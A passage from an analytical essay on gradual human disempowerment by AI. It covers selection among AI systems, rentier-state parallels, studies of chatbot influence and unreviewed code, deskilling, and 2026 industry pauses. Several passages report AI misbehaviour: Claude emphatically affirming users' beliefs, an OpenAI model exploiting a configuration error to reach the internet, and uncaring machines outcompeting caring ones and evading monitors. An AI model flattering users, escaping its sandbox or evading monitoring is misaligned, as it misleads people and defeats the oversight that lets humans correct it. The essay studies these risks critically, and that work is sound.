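| 10 | 73% | 21% |
| 100 | 96% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 21% |

The exact percentages depend on the units used to measure each side's welfare, so only the trends are meaningful. In the middle column, the machines have to be almost perfectly aligned because, as they become more capable, an extra unit of resources does more and more for their own goal compared with what it does for people. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals.

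The last column shows what happens if the premise is false. The premise would also be false if machines had goals that they could fully achieve. A machine that has to keep a warehouse tidy has little use for a second warehouse, but one that has to prove as many theorems as possible can always use more computers. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend safety specifications that a machine can fully satisfy, and limiting machines' goals in the same way would make people much safer here.

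The writer Matthew Barnett argues that a machine that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the machines could achieve their goals without taking anything people have. But people may also want to be able to correct the machines. Correcting a machine interferes with its goal, so some alignment would still be necessary, as in the off-switch game.

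### Which machines would spread

Even if developers build machines that care about people, less caring machines might replace the caring ones. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that it tends to favour selfishness. He uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this.

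Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and unequal success. AI systems meet all three, since companies use different models, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. He imagines a company that tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to do better.

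Hendrycks also thinks competition has already made AI less safe. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves and were much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but people chose those systems because they were useful.

The three conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not that selfish ones will. As with dog breeding, which traits spread depends on who does the selecting and what they want. Hendrycks answers that competition will lead people to stop checking the machines, after which ones that only seem useful can spread as easily as ones that are. His argument is therefore most convincing where buyers can't tell the difference. He accepts that unprecedented cooperation between countries and companies could prevent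 this.

In Mohseni's model, caring machines survive such competition if the average penalty for not caring is larger than the share of resources they leave to people. Suppose they leave a tenth, while uncaring machines keep everything and grow faster. If monitors catch half of the uncaring machines and confiscate 30% of their resources, the average penalty is 15%, so caring machines do better. If monitors catch only a quarter, the average penalty is 7.5% and the uncaring machines take over. When the monitors are drawn from the AI population, the 15% penalty is enough only while fewer than a third of the machines are uncaring.

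Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that needing people isn't enough to make machines treat them kindly, contrary to Samuel Butler's prediction. Suppose one family of AI systems improves public health, and healthier people maintain more computers. If every AI family benefits from those computers, the one that improved health has used its own resources to help competitors that contributed nothing.

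Helping can still spread if people reward the helpers in particular. In the model, each copy of a system either helps people, which uses up some of the resources it could have spent on multiplying, or only multiplies. Occasionally a failure hits every copy in a family at once. If people restore the helpful copies first, then helping works like insurance. Let $p$ be the chance of a failure in each generation of AI, $c$ the cost of helping, $s$ the accuracy with which people choose which copies to restore, and $a$ the machines' ability to restore themselves compared with people's ability to restore them. The share of copies that selection favours being helpful is then

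$$\frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s) + a}{2s - 1},$$

or zero if this is negative, and at most one. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, it works out as follows:

| People's accuracy | Machines' ability to restore themselves | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | A tenth of people's | 10% |
| 100% | A quarter of people's | 0% |

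People can do better if they also reward helpful copies when nothing has gone wrong. At 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal growth is enough for selection to favour a fully helpful population. So Lo and Zhao think selection need not favour selfishness, as long as people can recognise help and still have something to offer in return.

They doubt that this will last. Machines may learn to restore themselves, or become so numerous that people can't restore many of them. People may also leave it to others to identify helpful machines. And a population in which 20% of copies help may still do people more harm than good. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, the human population reached lasting growth within ten generations in 52% of runs. The outcome depended on when the failures happened. But Butler was right to the extent that, in the model,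 machines that can't restore themselves at all can't drive people to extinction, because they would decline too.

The argument about people leaving the work to others is less convincing, because carefulness is an inherited trait in the model, whereas a government could make checks compulsory within a year. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### Countries that live on oil

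Some governments already get most of their money from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Political scientists call these countries rentier states and have long suspected that their governments can ignore the people more easily. One reason is that a ruler with oil revenue can avoid consulting a parliament, as kings often had to do when they wanted taxes.

Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found in 2001 that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending reduced the demand for democracy, and that oil money also paid for repression. In 2004 he found that high taxes alone didn't make countries more democratic, but raising taxes relative to the services people received did. People may therefore object more to getting too little in return for their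 taxes than to paying them.

Other researchers dispute the link. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using records going back as far as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Many oil states had been undemocratic before anyone found oil there. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder moves to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took much of the profit that had gone to foreign companies.

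Experiments on how taxation affects citizens have also had conflicting results. Laura Paler found in Indonesia that people were more willing to monitor their local government when she led them to think about its tax revenue rather than its windfall revenue. In Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues found that people demanded about as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes.

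In their 2025 essays on the "intelligence curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine draw on research about oil-rich countries to argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have little reason to invest in ordinary people. Educating workers, they reason, is profitable only if somebody needs their work. They recommend developing technology that makes AI safer without concentrating power, spreading AI widely so that people remain useful, and strengthening democratic institutions.

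The evidence from oil supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. It suggests that such income can help an undemocratic government stay in power, but not that it usually destroys an established democracy. Norway was a democracy long before it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the money. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous services but little say over who governs, which is close to relative disempowerment.

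An oil state still needs soldiers, officials and doctors, but a state with capable enough machines might not, in which case the history of oil would understate the danger. However, AI may be easier to share widely than an oilfield. Norway's example also supports taxing AI early, while governments still need their citizens.

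## Whether human influence is already shrinking

If people's influence has already begun to fall, the fall should be measurable, but most of the available figures measure something else, such as how much people use machines or depend on them. Use doesn't have to lead to dependence, or dependence to a loss of influence. For example, a bank might use a machine to assess every loan application. It would also depend on the machine if its clerks had forgotten how to judge a loan. Its directors would have lost influence if they could no longer get the bank to do what they wanted.

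### What researchers have proposed to measure

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests figures that researchers could track for each of its three systems. Few of them exist as regular public statistics:

| System | Proposed measure | Does anyone collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers' share of national income | Yes, statistical offices do |
| Economy | AI's share of national income, separate from labour and capital | No official series |
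| Economy | Major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and AI spending that nobody supervises | No regular series |
| Culture | How much widely consumed content people mainly make | Some platforms publish figures |
| Culture | How common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | AI developers and academics, now and then |
| State | How complex laws are | Academics, now and then |
| State | AI's role in courts, policy and security forces | No regular series |
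| State | Whether democratic procedures still affect what happens | Academics, now and then |

Some of these figures are easy to misread. The music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but that these made up only about 0.5% of what people played. The share of new tracks therefore overstates how much AI music people hear. The complexity of laws is also a poor measure of human influence, because laws were getting longer well before AI, and a chatbot that explains them may leave citizens better able to follow them.

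The paper also leaves open how to tell whether AI is helping people do more or displacing their influence. Without an answer, rising AI use could be good or bad news.

### People who ask a chatbot what to do

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure disempowerment in daily life. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

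They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about a plan to clear a local forest. The chatbot might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgement by pressing her to put jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might be short of time and send in a comment that the chatbot wrote and that doesn't express her view, which would distort her action.

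A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such a distortion in a conversation. They compare this to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she knows about her illness, and so could disempower her, whether or not he ever does.

Anthropic's models did the sorting, so no researcher had to read private conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those where the question hardly arises, such as technical help, and those in which the user meant harm. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. A user who occasionally asks "should I send this now?" counts as a mild case of action distortion potential, and one who hands over decisions in many areas of life counts as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary:

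| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. The rates vary by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

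Small errors in the ratings could matter a great deal because severe cases are so rare. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this standard accepts "severe" where a person would have said "moderate". If the model rated one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, false alarms would make up about two thirds of the cases it rated severe for beliefs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

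Claude rarely pushed people into anything. Typically, a user looked for confirmation of a belief, Claude emphatically gave it, and the user built on it. Some users asked for whole romantic exchanges, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. In about one conversation in 2,100, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and in about one in 5,600, signs that a user had acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell the chatbot.

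The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within personal topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who give ratings may have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 300 they rate to complain about bad code and 30 that are potentially disempowering. If better models cut the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the share of rated conversations that are potentially disempowering rises from 3% to 3.75%, even though nobody is worse off.

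Users gave potentially disempowering conversations more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. This is a problem for developers who train models on people's ratings. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, and had the preference model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the available answers were, so it neither encouraged the behaviour much nor discouraged it.

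The study has no comparison group. Someone who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is a narcissist might otherwise have asked a friend or an internet forum and got a worse answer. The data also cover only single conversations with one company's chatbot, so they can't show what happens to anyone over time.

It also doesn't measure influence over society. A man who sends his girlfriend a message that Claude wrote still has his vote, his job and his savings. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way such losses could accumulate. People who work with AI may outcompete those who don't, and if they defer to it too much, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values. This is plausible, but the conversations don't test it.

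### Code that fewer people read

AI has taken over more work in software than in any other field. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise that work. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed these figures, and the company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

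The figures show heavy use, but they don't show that Anthropic's staff have lost influence. A novelist who dictates to a typist still controls the novel, as long as she reads what comes back. Whether staff keep their influence therefore depends partly on whether people still read the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer made to its software. Developers call a proposed change a pull request, and colleagues can review it before it is added. The company did not reach this goal until the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

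The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the human reviews were silent approvals, and the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened for every 100 changes the company used to make:

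| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as much code as before, but the amount that nobody reviewed had grown ninefold. The company's target was the number of finished changes, so it reflected the extra output but not the increase in unreviewed code. This is a small example of what Christiano expects to happen when institutions pursue what they can measure.

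The company could probably still reverse this. To return to reviewing 89% of changes, people would have to review 276 instead of 211, about 31% more. Commenting on 39% of changes would take nearly twice as many comments as now. This would be expensive but manageable, so the company seems to have delegated the checking rather than lost control of it. It would be worse if reviewers no longer understood the code well enough to judge it, but He and colleagues did not measure this.

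He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these checks would miss faults that take years to appear, and the changes labelled as AI-written may have been the safer ones. The company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, so He and colleagues think the effects are probably larger there than in most firms.

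Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and this share stayed nearly constant. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappears if every contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was already low before AI agents arrived, at about 50%, and then fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source changes made by people and AI together closed without any explicit review.

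Developers don't seem to accept AI review comments without checking them. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but 89% checked whether AI comments on those changes were valid. The paper's interviews suggest that developers use AI for reviewing because there is too much code to read. If so, the pressure to use AI may grow with the volume of code.

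### Doctors without their assistant

The easiest way to see whether people depend on a machine is to watch them work without it. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined what happened to doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera. The AI points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

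The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the fall a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at every centre, although The Hospitalist reports that the size of the fall varied greatly.

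According to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, doctors using the AI after it was introduced found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. They did worse with the AI than they had without it a few months earlier. They may have lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, such as age and sex, but a comparison of two short periods can't rule out that explanation.

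The review found no other direct evidence of such a loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which describes a trial using Norway's national quality registry, also calls the evidence scarce. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study's results as reassuring.

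If the Polish result is right, the doctors had come to depend on the AI, since they became worse at working without it. But hospitals could still switch the AI off, or have doctors practise without it, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. That seems right as long as the GPS keeps working and nobody else decides where the ship goes.

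### Jobs, firms and wages

Work is central to gradual disempowerment because people have influence through their ability to withhold their labor. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their study of young American workers. They found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

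A gap like this can open without layoffs if firms hire fewer beginners. Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022 and technology companies cut back, so AI may not explain the whole gap. If AI does explain much of it, the loss of training could matter more in the long run than the loss of jobs, because the beginners who check simple loan applications today are the people who could take over from an automated loan system in 2040.

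Most American firms still don't use AI. The share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures from August 2026. Programmers use AI much more, with over 70% using it every day in a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues. Changes in code review are therefore a poor guide to changes in the average firm.

The labour share is the part of the whole economy's income that goes to workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* puts it at around 60% of American GDP for over a century. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower measure, which leaves out farms and government, it fell from more than 60% around 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. This decline looks like what Kulveit and his co-authors fear, but much of it came before chatbots existed.

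The labour share also can't be used to distinguish their theory from Davidson's. If machines replaced all workers, it would fall to zero whether the income went to human shareholders who spent it as they liked or to companies that no person really directed. A high labour share is not very reassuring either, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise for years before they collapse.

### What would count against gradual disempowerment

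Kulveit and his co-authors expect that people could be rich and comfortable while they lose influence, so prosperity doesn't count against them. Other findings would:

| Measure | What it mainly shows | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code and research | Use | Very little, since people could keep control even if AI wrote everything |
| Human review of code | How much checking people delegate | Firms bring back careful review and don't lose business |
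| Doctors' results without AI | Dependence | Skills hold up, or return after a few weeks of practice |
| Young people's employment | How much firms need beginners | The gap closes while AI use keeps growing |
| Labour share | How much of the economy's income workers earn | It holds steady even after AI can do most tasks |
| Potentially disempowering conversations | Exposure to bad influence | A year later, AI users are happier with their decisions than similar people who didn't use it |

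None of this measures whether people get what they want from their society. Political scientists have tried to measure that for governments. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared what Americans wanted on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002 with what the government then did. They concluded that average citizens had almost no influence of their own after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised interest groups. Other researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of these questions, and that when they disagreed, middle-income Americans got their way nearly half the time.

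The dispute shows that influence is hard to measure even without AI. Anyone who claims a decline also has to state the starting point, which may have been lower than people assume. If researchers repeated the study for the 2020s and found that citizens had less influence, they would still need evidence that AI was the cause. To find it, they could compare government agencies that automated early with similar ones that automated late.

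## Whether people would notice in time and reverse course

People may feel they are losing influence long before researchers can measure the loss, and they may resist. Davidson expects a slow process to give them time to do so, while Kulveit expects them to have less power by the time they understand the problem. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in August 2026 that writers on gradual catastrophe hardly consider resistance.

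Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", both of which describe only feedback that makes the danger worse. For example, workers who lose their jobs also lose political influence, which makes it easier to automate more jobs. Jedlička points out that those workers might instead organise, as Hollywood's writers did when they went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI.

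### The labourers who broke threshing machines

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could redirect a gradual trend:

- People act on how they interpret a technology, whatever its measured effects. Depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money.
- Groups organise against a technology, and other groups organise to defend it.
- Early choices, such as the width of a railway track, become hard to change.
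- Countries have different laws and institutions, so they adopt a technology at different speeds.
- Some people grow attached to machines, while others resent them for limiting their freedom.

One of his examples is the Swing Riots. English farmers had bought threshing machines, which replaced the labourers' main winter work, beating grain from the straw by hand. From August 1830, labourers across the south and east of England broke hundreds of these machines. They had been poor for years but now blamed the machines. Some magistrates agreed and advised farmers to stop using them. Many farmers did so with little regret, because they paid the local tax that supported unemployed labourers. The government then sent soldiers. After trials, 19 people were hanged and nearly 500 were transported to Australia.

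Jedlička says that revolts like this often had only a brief direct effect. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose 1969 history of the riots he cites, concluded that the threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The labourers won years of winter work, although machines eventually threshed nearly all of England's grain.

The case supports Jedlička's claim that people are unlikely to lose control smoothly, but it is weaker evidence that they would keep control. The labourers succeeded partly because the machines saved farmers so little, whereas a country that gave up its automated army might lose a war. The government of 1830 also needed human soldiers to put the riots down. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that a state with automated security forces could suppress a revolt, and none of Jedlička's mechanisms rules this out.

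Some of the mechanisms could make it harder to reverse course. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers left. Adults who feel that way about an AI companion may vote against anyone who wants to restrict it. People who work for AI companies may do the same. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists" in conflict with "anti-AI radicals".

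Jedlička accepts that some of these conflicts could end in disempowerment, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades. His mechanisms therefore make loss of control less likely only if people resist while they still have leverage. They might do so if they react to superhuman AI before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect AI development. A warning that people will lose control could then prevent that from happening.

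### A diplomat for every town

Even a country whose citizens want to slow down may feel it has to keep up with its rivals. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, asks whether better advisers would help. He imagines several towns in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat that faithfully represents it.

The diplomats could compare thousands of possible treaties, find one that every town prefers to the race, and design inspections to enforce it. But Duvenaud thinks they might also discover new strategies that keep the race going. One is to make a binding threat first. Suppose North's diplomat builds a machine that nobody can switch off and that will start a war unless South gives up some land. If South knows this, its best choice is to give in. South's diplomat can foresee this and build such a machine too, and then neither town can back down. A town with a less capable diplomat might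 also refuse a complicated agreement to share power, because it fears that the details will eventually leave it with none.

Duvenaud isn't certain which effect would be stronger. He asks whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

One reply is that a properly designed machine would be an extension of its user, more like a pair of artificial legs than a porter who carries her. This resembles Butler's view of machines as limbs. It addresses the worry that the diplomat will replace the town's own judgement, but two towns that use such machines can still fight each other.

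Duvenaud also compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, but these earn less than humans who work for themselves. Companies bid for the forest and governments tax it, until even monkeys with investments have to sell their land and then can't afford the rent. The comparison shows how someone can lose everything despite having a loyal adviser. However, it assumes that many of the humans serve no monkey. If every machine served some person, people would still own the forest, though perhaps very few of them would.

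Davidson responds to the problem of arms races by saying that only a few dozen leaders need to agree. An agreement is more likely to hold with fewer parties. If each company has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 81% for four companies and 36% for 20. But even two parties can fail to agree if each gains enough by cheating.

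### When it pays to hold back

Suppose North and South each decide every year whether to race or hold back. The first number in each cell is what North gains that year, and the second is what South gains:

| | South holds back | South races |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **North races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the towns choose only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They both end up with 1, although they could both have had 3.

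Repetition can change this. Suppose each town holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. Let $p$ be the chance, after each year, that they will face the same choice again. A town that always holds back can expect a total of $3/(1-p)$. If it races, it gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, so holding back is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-p} \ge 5 + \frac{p}{1-p}, \quad \text{which means } p \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

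At $p$ = 0.9, for instance, holding back is worth 30 and racing is worth 14. Each town has a good reason to hold back even though no court enforces the agreement.

This calculation assumes that the other town can catch up. Suppose instead that a town that races alone for one year gains a lasting lead, worth $L$ in every later year whatever the other town does. Holding back is then at least as good only if $p \ge 2/(5-L)$:

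| Yearly value of the lead afterwards ($L$) | Chance of facing the choice again that restraint requires |
|---|---|
| 1 (the other town catches up) | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |

If a lead in AI is worth as much every year as peace, the threat of future retaliation can't prevent a race. The dispute about collective action therefore depends partly on whether one side could gain a lead that the other could never close. Self-improving AI might create such a lead.

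Advisers affect how long cheating stays hidden. If South takes two years to discover that North is racing, North collects 5 twice, and the required chance rises from 50% to 71% even without a lasting lead. If discovery takes three years, it rises to 79%. Diplomats would make restraint easier to sustain if they were better at inspection, and harder if they were better at concealment.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. If each town expects the other to race, both will race every year, and neither gains by being the only one to stop. Advisers who were good at building trust could be very useful here. But a leader who expects to leave office next year may care little about later retaliation, even if the towns will be neighbours for much longer.

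### How the way back could close

A society that agreed to reverse course might be unable to, because people had lost the necessary skills. In the 2000s, the United States wanted to refurbish some nuclear warheads but no longer knew how to make one of the materials in them, code-named Fogbank. The government had kept few records, and nearly everyone who understood the process had retired or left. Engineers relearned it, but this took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Few lost skills would attract that much funding, and a society that had also stopped training engineers would have nobody to relearn them.

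People may keep their skills and still be unable to take back control, because they have built infrastructure that only machines can run. Some fighter aircraft are so unstable that computers have to correct their flight many times a second, so even an excellent pilot can't fly them by hand. Similarly, people might have to rebuild an electricity market or a hospital designed around instant machine decisions before they could run it themselves.

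Institutions may also stop paying for human judgement because it is slow. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen in government. AI systems that compete for attention make sudden crises more visible than slow dangers. Officials want to respond quickly, so they let machines decide and move their experts from prevention to emergencies. Once the experts leave, the remaining staff can't challenge the machines' advice, which gives officials even more reason to delegate. Elections continue, but the winners mostly approve recommendations that nobody can assess.

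Sahoo represents this with an equation for $C$, people's capacity to challenge and change what the machines recommend:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - 0.08\,D_t - 0.09\,u_t).$$

Here $D_t$ is the share of decisions that machines make without human deliberation in year $t$, and $u_t$ is 1 if people leave their capacity unused that year and 0 if they use it. If machines make every decision and people never use their capacity, it falls by 17% a year. Below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution is willing to pay.

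The story is plausible, but the equation doesn't support it. In it, capacity can never rise, so people can't recover whatever they do. Jedlička criticises this kind of one-way feedback. The rates are also doubtful. One of the papers that Sahoo cites for the loss of unused skills is about short-term memory, and its title begins "No temporal decay". There is therefore very little reason to trust his estimates of how many years people have left.

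A simpler calculation shows how people could pass a point of no return without noticing it. Suppose that going back to human clerks would be worth £10 million to a town and would cost £2 million today. The cost rises by 20% a year as clerks retire and other firms build systems that rely on the loan machine. After nine years it exceeds £10 million, and going back is no longer worthwhile. Nothing else happens that year, so someone who looked only at how well the machine was working would see no change.

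Sahoo proposes protecting the budgets of institutions that work on prevention, and requiring human deliberation for some important decisions even when it is slower. In the example, the town could have a few clerks keep up their skills. Sahoo also warns that a formal right to appeal can make matters worse. If machines review the appeals and almost none succeed, the procedure may reassure people without giving them any influence.

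### Pauses and promises in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. It warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The employees therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement is good evidence that people close to the technology had noticed a danger, but they were asking for the ability to slow down later.

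On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. That supports Davidson's view that a few leaders can agree quickly, but endorsing a slower pace is much easier than actually slowing down.

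Later that month, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut off internet access and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the pause hurt OpenAI competitively. It also accepts that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control, and proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

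Anthropic announced on the same day that it would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. No incident forced the delay, so it is better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's pause. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will recover some of the lost time.

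These decisions show that companies can stop for a few weeks even when it does them some harm, but it is less clear whether they would stop for longer. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect this from the payoff table, since a company that is behind, or only just ahead, risks the most by holding back alone. A promise to pause only with a significant lead is weakest in a close race, when other companies are also most tempted to take risks.

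In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He hopes responsible companies will set an example, and asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. If caution attracts talented staff, companies give up less by holding back. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, and so encourages others to race as well.

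Amodei agrees that voluntary restraint isn't enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments and wants a law that binds every frontier company. Companies would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. The law would also place outside evaluators inside each company, which should expose cheating sooner. Such a law would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, at least within one country.

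An agreement between the companies may not replace a law. A Chinese version of the same report, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, notes that a joint slowdown by competitors might count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits includes no penalty for breaking them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down, and his company sells many of the chips a faster race would require.

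So far the American government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

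The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether they have done so. But the controls are meant to catch models that do something unexpected, such as entering a computer system without permission, so a loan system that works exactly as its bank intends would pass even as the bank's last loan clerks retired.

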